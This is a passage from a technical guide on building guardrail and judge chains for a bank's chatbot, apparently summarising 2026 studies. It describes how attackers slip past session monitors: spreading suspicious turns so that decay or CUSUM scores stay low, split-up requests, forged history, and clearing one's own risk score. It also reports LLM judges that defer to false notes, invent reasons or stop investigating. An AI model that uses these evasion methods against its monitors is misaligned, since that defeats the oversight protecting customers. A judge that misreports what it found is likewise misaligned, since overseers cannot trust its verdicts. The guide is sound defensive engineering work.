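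The false alarm rates reported on 1,000 ordinary chats are hard to interpret. For thresholds from the original benchmark, the paper's text gives 11.6% for the network and 0% for the type-blind variant, but its table gives 0% for the network and 60% for the variant. For thresholds from the paraphrased benchmark, both text and table give 20% for the network and 0% for the variant. After training on five types of attack, the type-blind variant flagged every ordinary chat at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. The paper also reports that recall rose from 90% to 100% with this increase in the threshold, which is impossible if both figures come from the same scores. Until somebody repeats the test, a bank can assume only that it would have to set the threshold on its own traffic, and that a small error in setting it could cause many false alarms.

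The network had even more trouble with new kinds of attack. The team trained it on all but one type and tested it on the type left out. On the original benchmark it scored 1.000 on worn-down refusals, 0.447 on split-up requests and 0.000 on fact-collecting, meaning it ranked every fact-collecting attack below every harmless twin. Training on four types and testing on a fifth raised the average to 0.628, but split-up requests and fact-collecting stayed below 0.5. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik therefore don't claim that the network works on types of attack it hasn't been trained on.

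### When a compact record is worth keeping

Qwen3Guard read the whole transcript and did better than the network on the human-written attacks, with no training on the benchmark. The results table lists its AUROC as above 0.95, but also shows that it had to flag every harmless chat to catch 90% of attacks. These figures can't both be right, because a detector with that many false alarms couldn't have such a high AUROC. If the AUROC is correct, it's unclear why a system should keep a compact record instead of reading the whole transcript.

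The usual reason to keep a running record of risk is to avoid rereading the whole conversation after every message. A guard that rereads everything reads one turn, then two, then three, for a total of 36 turns over an eight-turn session and 8,256 over a 128-turn session. If it could update a record from only the newest turn, it would read 8 and 128. Caching the guard's earlier computations narrows the gap but takes memory.

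The framework's current software doesn't achieve that saving because it recalculates the three signals over the whole conversation. This took 73 milliseconds for a new turn in an eight-turn session and 1,743 milliseconds at 128 turns. The network took 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn session. Llama Guard 3 processed a full eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. The team says Qwen3Guard takes about 1.2 seconds, but its timing table has no measurement for that model.

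A better design processes each turn once. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) converts each new user message into an embedding and passes it to a recurrent network, which updates its memory in under 20 milliseconds on a modest GPU. Each new embedding also goes directly to the final classifier, so that it can detect a blatant attack even after a series of harmless messages. On 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations, the system had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two well-known guard models. The result needs an independent test because the researchers work for the company that developed the system and keep part of its training data private.

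Rereading can also fail. In *AgentHazard*, joining all the steps of a task into one text raised the best guard's detection rate to only 27%. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard, which did so well on the human-written conversations, detected between 15% and 17%. The largest did no better than the smallest, so the likely cause is that their training included few examples of this kind of harm, and a longer input can't correct that.

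For other policies, keeping a record or rereading the conversation adds little. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each exchange between a user and a chatbot separately, and the average of these ratings closely tracked the ratings of whole conversations. A close match on average could still hide a few conversations in which context mattered a great deal, but a company with such a policy could reasonably start with turn-level checks.

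For the bank's short chats, rereading the transcript is probably the better default. A compact record is worth using when sessions are too long to reread, when the bank isn't allowed to keep the text, or when the relevant fact was never in the text, such as whether a customer has passed the identity check. The bank could also use a compact record as the low-compute first stage of a cascade. On the human-written test, a network set to catch 90% of attacks would have sent about a sixth of the harmless chats to Qwen3Guard instead of all of them, but the other 10% of attacks would never have reached Qwen3Guard.

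### When the same action is safe or unsafe

The records described so far hold a level of suspicion, but an agent's checks often need more specific information, such as which recipient an earlier step selected. "Send the notification" complies with a shop's policy if the message is going to the verified contact on the order, but violates it if an earlier step selected someone else. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether guards can tell these cases apart.

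The benchmark's core has 100 pairs of workflows. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but earlier steps make it a violation in one and allowed in the other. The violations arise in four ways: harmless facts combine into sensitive ones, the destination is wrong, a required approval is missing, or the agent has moved on to something the user didn't ask for. The benchmark also includes 54 tasks in which the risk is visible locally, for example in the action itself.

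Cong and colleagues define three measures:

- Residual risk is the share of risky workflows in which a guard leaves the violation in place. Lower is better.
- State-reconstruction gain is the share of violations that an auditor detects with the workflow's state, minus the share detected from the final action alone.
- Constant-action specificity is the share of harmless twins that the auditor correctly allows. It prevents an auditor from scoring well by flagging every notification.

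The auditor is a language model, GPT-4o-mini in the main tests. It is prompted to list the facts that matter to the policy, such as the recipient, the approval status and the contents of the draft, using only what the history and business records support. It then judges the action against those facts. The model detected 9% of the violations when given only the final action and 96% when given the reconstructed state, a gain of 87 percentage points. With the reconstructed state, it also allowed 94% of the harmless twins. Four other models had detection gains of 79 to 85 points.

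The guards differed mainly in whether they reasoned about state.

| Guard | What it uses | Residual risk, locally visible tasks | Residual risk, state-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step rules | The current step | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| History rules | All the earlier steps | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Language-model judge | Mainly the current action | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| GuardAgent | Reasoning over the whole workflow | 0.08 | 0.39 |

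(The column for locally visible tasks covers the 30 simplest ones.)

Giving rules the whole history removed only 8% of the state-dependent risk. In the notification example, the agent opens the order, finds a template, looks up a contact and attaches the document. No step is forbidden, so a rule that searches the history for a forbidden step finds nothing. A guard has to work out which contact the message is now addressed to and compare it with the verified contact on the order. Cong and colleagues also tried a reader that received every earlier step but didn't write down the state. They report that it also failed to close the gap, but give no figure.

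Part of this result follows from the benchmark's design. Its core excludes any workflow in which one step or a recognisable sequence revealed the violation, so history rules were bound to do badly. The 92% therefore doesn't measure how often such cases occur in practice. The auditor also received business records, such as approvals and sensitivity labels, as well as the history. Some of its advantage may come from those records rather than from organising the facts. A test that gave every guard the same records would separate the two explanations.

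The auditor also measured the other guards. It agreed well with human labels, but a flaw in its judgment would affect every row of the table. If only 1% of these actions broke the policy, 96% recall with a 6% false positive rate would give a precision of about 14%. The true precision might be higher, since the harmless twins are difficult by design. In an audit of a working marketing agent, the false positive rate on harmless workflows was 2.5%. Residual risk in that audit was 0.61, although a conventional count of bad outcomes put violations at only 8%.

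Unlike the recurrent networks, the auditor keeps nothing between actions. It rebuilds the state from the history each time, at a median of 430 milliseconds and an estimated $0.0028 per audited action. The bank could avoid much of that work by having its payment software record facts as they occur, such as that the customer's identity was verified and that one refund of £40 was paid to the customer's own account. An ordinary rule could then check the next refund request against that record.

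### Counting the same evidence twice

A list of facts can record "one refund paid" without any calculation, but a suspicion score has to combine evidence. The score will be inaccurate if the software treats repeated evidence as new.

Suppose 1% of sessions are harmful, and a check's flag is 20 times likelier in a harmful session than in a harmless one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of harm by that ratio:

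odds after the flag = 1/99 × 20 = 20/99, or a probability of 16.8%

Now another check flags the same message, and its flag is also 20 times more likely when there is harm. If the two checks err independently, the odds become 400/99 and the probability rises to 80%. But if the second check just repeats the first, perhaps because it uses the same model or copies the saved score, its flag was certain to follow and adds no information. The correct probability is then still 16.8%, but session state that counts both flags will show 80%. If the bank ends sessions above 50%, it will end these, and five out of six of the customers will have done nothing wrong.

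Most pairs of checks are somewhere in between. As in a cascade, the right multiplier for another check's flag depends on how often that check flags harmful and harmless sessions that are already flagged. If it flags 90% of the harmful ones and 60% of the harmless ones, its flag multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5, and the probability rises from 16.8% to 23%.

The same evidence can enter the record more than once even if nobody has added a redundant check. If a classifier reads the last five turns at every turn, it reads a suspicious sentence five times, and a total that doesn't correct for repeats counts it five times. A verdict replayed after a crash can also be counted twice. In Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik's network, the refusal probability and the refusal trend both come from the chatbot's replies, and the turn filter may score those replies as well. A trained network can learn to discount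 this overlap if live conversations resemble its training data, but a sum with fixed weights can't.

The bank can prevent the simplest duplicates by recording which message caused each flag and counting only the strongest flag from related checks on the same message. This doesn't account for flags on different messages that share a cause. A customer who works in fraud prevention might mention scams in all ten of his messages and trigger ten flags, but these amount to only one piece of evidence because they all result from his job.

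### Decay and resets

Even a flag counted only once may be wrong, and the designer has to decide how long it lasts. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in 7.7% of harmless eight-turn sessions and 39% of 50-turn ones. If flags never expire, each of those customers remains under suspicion until the session ends. A later check that receives the saved score may also be biased toward it.

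Corll's formula has this weakness because it uses the highest turn score so far, which never falls. Suppose a novelist's message matches two patterns, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The message scores 0.8, above the threshold of 0.7, so the software would block every later request that includes the message in its history. Corll found no false alarms in 60 harmless conversations that each contained one sentence from an attack, but role play and creative writing caused false alarms among the real conversations in the test.

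Decay makes old evidence count for less, so an innocent customer who has been flagged recovers quickly. The record might store evidence as the logarithm of the multiplier on the odds of harm, keep 80% of its previous value at each turn, and add any new evidence. After five clean turns, a flag that had multiplied the odds by 20 multiplies them by only 2.7, and the probability of harm falls from 16.8% to 2.6%.

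Decay lowers the recorded risk of a patient attacker just as quickly. Suppose every fifth message is slightly suspicious, and each one independently doubles the odds of harm. Without decay, ten such messages raise the probability of harm from 1% to 91%. With 20% decay per turn, it never reaches 3%, however long the attack continues. Similarly, Albrethsen and colleagues note that an attacker can defeat a record limited to the last few turns by spreading the attack over more turns than the record covers.

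Another method, which Corll cites as a model for accumulating evidence, is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Statisticians use it to detect a change in a process. A common version is:

total = the larger of 0 and (previous total + this turn's score − expected score)

If ordinary turns have an expected score of 0.1, each of the man's messages at 0.3 adds 0.2 to the total, which passes 0.7 on his fourth message. A single false alarm of 0.5 adds 0.4. If the customer's other messages score 0.05, the total falls by 0.05 per turn and returns to zero after eight turns. The total can't go below zero, so an attacker can't use a long, innocent opening to offset later risky messages. But the patient attacker can still avoid detection by following each message at 0.3 with four at 0.05, which remove the 0.2 it added.

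The recurrent network in *DeepContext* learns how much to forget. One set of learned values controls how much each turn overwrites the memory, and another controls how much of the old memory the network uses to interpret the new turn. The network could therefore keep a clue about a weapon through ten turns of small talk and drop a misunderstanding after one turn. But a bank employee can't tell from the 2,048 numbers in its memory why a customer is still under suspicion.

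Suspicion and facts in the record should decay at different rates. A false alarm from 20 turns ago is weak evidence about the current message. But the man who learned his mother's phone number 20 turns ago still has it, and a refund paid this morning still counts towards today's limit. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik suggest letting old disclosures fade to save memory in very long sessions, but they acknowledge that a limited memory can miss a person whom the user mentions at turn 5 and returns to at turn 45. For the bank, letting disclosures fade would hide the pattern the record is meant to reveal.

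The same distinction helps with resets. If everything returns to zero when a chat closes, the man can ask three questions, open a new chat and ask three more. The bank could store disclosures with the mother's account, so they carry over to new sessions, and let the suspicion score expire when the chat closes. It could also clear the score when new evidence explains the flags, for instance if he proves that he has power of attorney. The bank would then need to control who can write to the record, because an attacker who could enter that proof could clear his own score.

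A mild response limits the harm a mistaken record can do before it is cleared. The framework recommends starting with a warning and a request to clarify the user's intent, then requiring extra confirmation or authentication, then switching to a more cautious model, and ending the session only if the risk persists. It also suggests waiting for a sustained period of low risk before clearing a session, so that one polite message doesn't undo a warning. At a score of 0.43, the bank could ask the man to verify his authority to act for his mother before the chatbot gives him the sixth fact. This check would take a real son with the right papers a few minutes.

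## What happens when a later check sees an earlier verdict

A session record can also hold verdicts. Suppose the bank's classifier flags a message as likely fraud, and the software passes that verdict to a language model that judges the same message. A correct flag may keep the language model from missing a fraud, but a wrong one may lead it to misjudge a message it would otherwise have judged correctly.

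This is anchoring, which psychologists first studied in people. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) describes Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's best-known demonstration. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of UN members are African countries. They answered 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

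An earlier verdict usually carries some information about the message, so sharing it with a later check can turn a wrong verdict correct (a helpful flip) as well as a correct verdict wrong (a harmful flip). Researchers have measured harmful flips much more often than helpful ones.

### Random scores presented as real

Kapetanovic and colleagues asked eight language models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The texts were summaries, code reviews, pieces of creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. Each model scored each text under three conditions:

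- The prompt gave no history.
- The prompt described the text as a revision.
- The prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score.

The prior score was a random number below 4, but the prompt presented it as a real evaluation. The team ran each combination of model, text and condition 100 times at each of four randomness settings. About 185,000 of the 192,000 attempted evaluations produced usable scores.

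Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores when the prompt included a prior score than when it contained no history. The drops ranged from 0.03 points to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41. The eighth model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no clear change. Because many texts scored close to 4, moderate shifts changed many decisions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22.3 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.4.

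In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, the size of the prior score hardly mattered. With no history, GPT-4.1 had a 93% probability of giving a score that began with 5. With a prior score in the prompt, that probability fell to almost zero and nearly all of it moved to scores that began with 4, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on one of the summaries, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score, so a developer can't assume that a single correction would remove the effect.

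The third condition added both a score and an attempt number, so the score alone may not explain the whole shift. The team never used a prior score above the threshold, so this experiment can't show whether a prior score of 4.8, for example, would raise later scores.

### Wrong labels on real messages

The same team ran a second experiment on 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly.

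GPT-4.1 judged the 222 misclassified messages with and without the classifier's wrong label. It corrected 21.6% of them without the label and 11.3% with it. It repeated the classifier's mistake on 81.5% with the label and 65.8% without it, so two checks can make the same errors even when the later one doesn't see the earlier verdict.

For each of the 219 messages the classifier had labelled correctly, the team picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without any label. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 when that label was in the prompt, a harmful flip rate of 10.2%.

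Kapetanovic and colleagues never showed GPT-4.1 a correct earlier label, so they measured the harm from sharing labels but not the benefit. GPT-4.1 corrected 23 fewer of the 222 misclassified messages when it saw the wrong labels. If the chain passed on the classifier's actual labels, the correct ones would have to raise GPT-4.1's score on the other 219 messages from 167 to 190 (87%) to offset that loss. GPT-4.1 followed wrong labels often enough to make such a gain plausible, but nobody has measured it.

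Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested correct earlier answers as well as wrong ones, but used multiple-choice questions rather than compliance labels. Four small open-weight models answered each question, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers in this condition and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones.

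Wrong peers increased harmful revisions by 47 percentage points, while correct peers increased helpful ones by only 19. Part of this difference is probably because the questions a model first answers wrongly tend to be harder. The effect also varied widely between models. Qwen2.5 7B adopted the unanimous answer almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, while Gemma 2 9B rarely changed its answer.

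### A judge that can check for itself

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that can use tools to look up facts ignore a false note. The judges reviewed AI agents' work on about 980 tasks from five datasets, which covered files, databases, web research, terminal commands and software repairs. They could read everything the agent had done and check it with tools such as code, database queries or web searches. Automated tests supplied the correct verdict for each task.

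Each judge reviewed each task three times, and the team took the majority verdict. The judge then reviewed the task three more times with a sentence added to its instructions, claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The table combines the results from all five datasets.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Harmful flips (share of correct verdicts) | Helpful flips (share of wrong verdicts) | Accuracy with the note |
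|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

Adding the note took Opus from the most accurate judge to the least accurate. Brown and colleagues report that the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, which roughly matches Opus's overall rate. Rates on individual datasets varied more. The note overturned 3% of Sonnet's correct verdicts on software repairs but 77% of Qwen3's on database tasks, although the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts. Sonnet may also have had an advantage, because the agents in two of the datasets ran on Sonnet 4.6.

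The team sorted the harmful flips into three types:

- In over-trust, the judge reaches the correct conclusion and then defers to the note. One agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, wrote that it deferred to the expert, and failed the work.
- In hallucination, the judge invents a reason to agree with the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed the work on the theory that the real test would look in a different folder.
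- In under-investigation, the judge stops too early. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead analysed a 12-row table that it had made up. Without a note, the judge counted the real records and discovered the problem. After a note that said the work was complete, it never ran that count and rated the work 95% complete.

A panel of three language models classified 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's as over-trust. The two open-weight judges' flips were spread more evenly across the three types. Three people independently labelled 97 of the flips and also found over-trust the most common type, at 73%, but they found much less hallucination than the panel did.

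The two Claude judges flipped more often in reviews where they took more steps, so Brown and colleagues argue that prompting them to look harder won't solve the problem. The correlation alone is weak evidence, since difficult tasks probably take more steps and leave more room for doubt. The high share of over-trust cases is better evidence, because in those cases the judge had already found the answer.

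### Which notes have the most influence

To compare different notes, the same team had Sonnet 4.6 review failed work and mark which error types it contained, from a fixed list of seven or nine. Each note claimed the work contained every type on the list. The table shows the share of previously unmarked types that Sonnet marked after reading each note.

| Feature of the note | Version | Share of remaining error types marked |
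|---|---|---|
| Wording | States that the errors are present | 65.2% |
| | Says that an earlier review flagged them and they should be verified | 21.6% |
| Certainty | "definitely" | 62.4% |
| | "likely" | 40.9% |
| | "possibly" | 21.9% |
| Source | Domain expert | 79.8% |
| | No named source | 61.9% |
| | Automated checker | 53.5% |
| | Earlier language-model judge | 38.1% |
| Position | System prompt | 77.2% |
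| | User message at the end | 65.6% |
| | Assistant message at the end of the agent's record | 43.2% |

In a guardrail chain, the earlier verdict usually comes from an automated checker or another language model. Notes from these sources had less influence than notes from an expert, but their influence was still substantial. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also reports that language models give more weight to human experts' judgments than to those of other models.

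Developers can change the wording more easily. The note "An automated check flagged possible impersonation, which should be verified" would probably sway a judge less than "This message is fraud." But these figures measure only how far a note moved the judge, so they don't show whether the milder wording would also produce fewer helpful flips.

In four of the five datasets, a note falsely claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than one falsely claiming success. On web research, for example, the rates were 53% and 14%. Software repairs were the exception, at 21% and 36%, perhaps because a judge that has seen a test pass is less likely to accept a claim that the work failed.

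Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, found a similar asymmetry in safety labels, which are closer to a guardrail's usual work. They asked six open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to label items as safe or unsafe. The models then labeled each item again after a message in which six simulated peers either agreed on a label or abstained. When the peers' label contradicted the verdict a model gave when the peers abstained, the models switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75% of the time but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 17% of the time.

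All six models called the harmless question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe when they judged it alone, but unsafe after reading the peers' message. Across the six datasets, wrong peers raised the models' average false positive rate from 56.5% to 87.5%. A majority vote didn't help, because the same message had pushed most of the models in the same direction. The vote's false positive rate rose from 43% to 100%, while the share of harmful items it missed rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%.

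These models were poor reviewers even when they judged alone, flagging 36.4% of harmless items. Asking them again with six abstaining peers raised that to 56.5%. Better models may do much better, and the proprietary models that Hu and Qu tested varied widely. But if the asymmetry also holds in the bank's chain, shared verdicts will cause more false alarms than missed frauds.

### How accurate an earlier verdict must be

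None of these studies calculates how often an earlier verdict must be right for sharing it to help, but their flip rates allow an estimate. Let

- a = the judge's accuracy without the earlier verdict
- r = the probability that the earlier verdict is right
- h = the harmful flip rate
- b = the helpful flip rate

Assume that the two checks' errors are independent and that an earlier verdict has no effect when it agrees with the judge's own. Sharing then does harm only when the judge would have been right and the earlier verdict is wrong, which costs a × (1 − r) × h. It helps only when the judge would have been wrong and the earlier verdict is right, which gains (1 − a) × r × b. The gain is larger than the loss when

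r > (a × h) / (a × h + (1 − a) × b)

In their test of remedies, Brown and colleagues measured a harmful flip rate of 18% and a helpful flip rate of 30% for Sonnet 4.6. At those rates, an earlier verdict helps a judge that is 80% accurate only if it is right more than about 71% of the time:

(0.80 × 0.18) / (0.80 × 0.18 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.144 / 0.204 = 71%

An earlier verdict must be right more than about 84% of the time to help a judge that is 90% accurate. The threshold is higher for more accurate judges because they make fewer mistakes that the earlier verdict could correct and have more correct verdicts that it could change.

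The break-even point depends heavily on the flip rates, which are uncertain even for one judge. The counts for all five datasets give Sonnet flip rates of 11% and 33%, instead of 18% and 30%. At Sonnet's measured accuracy of 75%, the break-even point is 49% with flip rates of 11% and 33%, and 64% with 18% and 30%. The same calculation gives 57% for Qwen3, 62% for GPT-OSS and 66% for Opus.

An earlier check can't correct the judge's mistakes if it makes the same ones, so shared errors raise the break-even point. If the earlier check is also wrong on half of the cases that the 80% accurate judge gets wrong, the break-even point rises from 71% to 73%. If it is wrong on three-quarters of them, the break-even point rises to 77%.

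The value of an earlier verdict depends on the earlier check's accuracy on the items the judge receives, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. In the bank's cascade, check A was right about 95% of all requests, but only 16% of the requests it flagged were harmful. Check B received only flagged requests, so a fraud verdict passed on from check A would be wrong 84% of the time.

Suppose the bank added that note and B had Sonnet's flip rates of 18% and 30%. Without the note, and with independent errors, B correctly cleared 4,851 harmless requests and missed 95 harmful ones. The note would cause about 873 new false alarms and catch about 29 more harmful requests. Precision would fall from 89.6% to about 48%, while recall would rise only from 85.5% to 88.4%.

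Every request B receives would carry the same note, so the note couldn't help B distinguish fraud from ordinary requests. It could only make B more likely to flag every request. If the bank wants that, it can lower B's threshold and measure the effect. A's score or its reason for the flag would vary between requests, so either might help B distinguish them.

### Telling the judge to ignore the note

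Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The first was a one-line instruction telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The second was a longer set of rules based on the judge's past runs. The third was a checklist that required the judge to cite evidence for each requirement. The fourth was a second review that overturned any failing verdict that lacked a specific observed failure.

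The last column of the table uses the formula above for a judge that is 80% accurate.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | How often the earlier verdict must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 71% |
| One-line instruction | 5% | 12% | 63% |
| Rules from past runs | 8% | 13% | 71% |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 77% |
| Second review of failing verdicts | 16% | 29% | 69% |

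The team emphasises that effective remedies also reduce helpful flips, and by more percentage points than harmful ones. The one-line instruction lowered harmful flips by 13 points and helpful flips by 18. But it removed a larger share of the harmful flips (72%) than of the helpful ones (60%). The instruction therefore lowers the break-even point, while the evidence checklist raises it.

The one-line instruction limits the harm from a bad earlier check but also reduces the gain from a good one. If the earlier verdict is right 60% of the time, sharing it lowers the accuracy of an 80% accurate judge by 2.2 percentage points without the instruction and 0.2 points with it. If the earlier verdict is right 80% of the time, sharing it raises the judge's accuracy by 1.9 points without the instruction and 1.1 with it. The instruction helps when the earlier verdict is right less than about 74% of the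 time. In the bank's cascade, precision would fall to about 72% with the instruction, instead of 48% without it.

These estimates are optimistic because the team knew what kind of note the test would use when they wrote the instruction. A similar warning had mixed results in the experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues. On the compliance messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the warning reduced GPT-4.1's harmful flips from 10.2% to 4.3%, and the wrong labels no longer lowered its overall accuracy. The warning didn't help on the one summary they used to test remedies for numerical scores, where the prior score lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it.

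Asking for step-by-step reasoning worsened the effect on that summary to 0.63 points. It helped on the 222 messages that the classifier had misclassified, but mainly when GPT-4.1 didn't receive the wrong label.

| Prompt | Errors corrected without the label | Errors corrected with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| With the warning | 29.7% | 22.5% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 36.9% | 22.5% |

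With either addition to the prompt, GPT-4.1 still corrected fewer errors when it received the label. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore recommend leaving earlier scores and labels out of the prompt when the workflow allows it. A developer could also reveal them only after the judge has recorded its own verdict. That step alone doesn't prevent harmful flips if the judge may then revise its verdict, since models in both experiments with simulated peers made such flips even though they had answered alone first.

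Brown and colleagues object to hiding earlier verdicts altogether, because some notes lead a judge to useful evidence. In one task, an agent claimed that a certain film was on a director's published list of favourites. The website blocked the judge from opening the list, and without a note the judge accepted the claim. When given a note saying that the work was incomplete, the judge found an archived copy of the list, which didn't include the film, and correctly failed the work.

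About a third of the helpful flips came from new checks like this one. In another 29%, the judge deferred to a note that was correct, and in the rest it reinterpreted evidence it already had. A chain might keep much of the benefit by passing on what to check and leaving out the verdict. For example, the bank's classifier could report that the account name doesn't match the customer's, and the language model could verify that. None of these teams tested that kind of note.

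### Past cases as earlier verdicts

A judge can also see its earlier verdicts on other items, because developers sometimes run many items through one conversation to save tokens. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested 12 models on content moderation, code review and nutrition questions, after conversations in which most answers were "yes" or most were "no". The earlier answers shifted later verdicts slightly, and about twice as much on items where the model was uncertain. Five earlier items had the same effect as 50, so a bank that wants to avoid the shift should start a new conversation for each message.

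Other developers supply earlier decisions deliberately. The bank could retrieve three similar refund requests and their outcomes to help its chatbot treat customers consistently. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how such cases affect a decision when the written policy and the request stay the same.

The team tested one refund request under a paraphrase of the policy of Steam, an online games shop. The policy guarantees a refund within 14 days of purchase if the customer has played for less than two hours, and leaves other requests to discretion. The customer had bought a game 9 days earlier and played for three hours, and an update had since removed the online mode that the shop advertised. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided the request after reading three nearly identical ones that the policy gave reason to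 deny. When the record showed that the shop had denied all three, the model never approved the new request in six attempts. When the team changed only the recorded outcomes to "approve", the model approved it every time.

The team repeated the test with 65 borderline requests under nine policies. For each request, they wrote three similar cases that deserved approval and three that deserved denial, and showed each set with different recorded outcomes. The table gives the percentage of new requests that DeepSeek approved.

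| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded outcomes of earlier cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by an average of about 42 percentage points. The facts of those cases had the opposite effect. With no outcomes shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26 points lower after it read cases that deserved approval than after it read cases that deserved denial. One possible explanation is contrast, because a customer who played for three hours looks worse next to three who each played for less than two.

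Accurate past cases change the decision. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests. Correctly recorded approvals lowered that to 44.1%, and correctly recorded denials lowered it to 28.7%.

Three people judged 40 of the requests to test whether the facts of the past cases mainly stopped DeepSeek from approving requests that deserved denial, which would make their effect a useful correction. The facts shifted approvals about as much on requests that the people would approve (25 points) as on those they would deny (23 points), so they moved some decisions away from the human answer.

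GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects on the same requests, 33 points for the outcomes and 21 for the facts. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed an outcome effect of 31 points on a separate set of invented policies, where the team didn't test the effect of the facts. These three are the newest judges in the main experiments on earlier verdicts and past cases. Kapetanovic et al., Brown et al. and Yao et al. tested no Gemini or GPT-6 model as a judge, and no Claude model newer than Opus 4.7 except Haiku 5.5. They also tested only general-purpose models, so their flip rates may not apply to purpose-built guard models.

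The outcome effect was much smaller when the past cases were less similar to the request. In a separate DeepSeek run, it fell from 43 points to 9 when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, while the effect of the facts was still 22 points. On requests outside the borderline group, the outcome effect with these cases was only 4 points. The bank can therefore expect past outcomes to have the most influence when a borderline request matches a stored case in almost every detail.

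That also makes wrong records most dangerous in borderline cases. In another test on the invented policies, Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the stored outcomes, either at random or in the cases that the search ranked highest. They then measured how far DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the errors, compared with its decisions when the store was correct.

| What DeepSeek received | Shift with random errors (points) | Shift with errors in the top-ranked cases (points) |
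|---|---|---|
| Stored outcomes | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored outcomes and an instruction to work out each one again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Facts only | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Facts and new outcomes from a model that hadn't seen the stored ones | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |

The instruction barely helped when the errors were in the top-ranked cases. Deciding each retrieved case again in a separate step worked better, although the model that did this also made mistakes. On the team's planned measure, which counts those mistakes, this method reduced the shift caused by random errors by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of the 70% goal. For the bank, it would also mean up to three extra model calls per refund request. The bank could avoid most of those calls by checking each case once, before it enters the store, and could use past cases only for requests that the written rules don't settle.

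## How shared state becomes wrong or is manipulated

In the tests with past refund cases, the researchers put the wrong outcomes into the store themselves. In a working chain, a false value can come from a customer's text, a software fault, another customer's session or a mistake by an earlier check. A later check that reads the value usually can't identify which of these caused it.

### Who writes and who reads

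For each item that its checks share, the bank can list who writes it and which checks rely on it.

| Shared state | Who can write it | Which checks rely on it | What a false value can cause | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten text | The redactor | Every later check, and often the chatbot's model | A missed harm if the rewrite removed evidence; a false block if it damaged harmless text | Keep the original where only a few checks can read it |
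| Scores | A classifier or probe, and the software that adds up scores | Routing rules, costlier checks, session checks | A missed harm if a low score keeps the next check from running; a false block or lockout if a high score persists | One writer, a permitted range, expiry |
| Free-text reasons | A model that acts as a check, often quoting a user or document | Later model checks, human reviewers, the chatbot on a retry | A missed harm or false block if a later model treats quoted text as an instruction | Fixed codes instead of sentences |
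| Conversation history | The bank's server, or the customer's device if the server accepts its copy | Checks on replies, tool calls and whole sessions | A missed harm if someone forges a tool result; a false block if another customer's messages get in | Load history from the bank's own storage |
| User attributes, such as "identity verified" | Account software, or the customer if the bank accepts his claims | Checks on tool calls and replies | A missed harm if a stranger counts as verified; a lockout if the real customer counts as a fraudster | Accept each attribute only from the system responsible for it |
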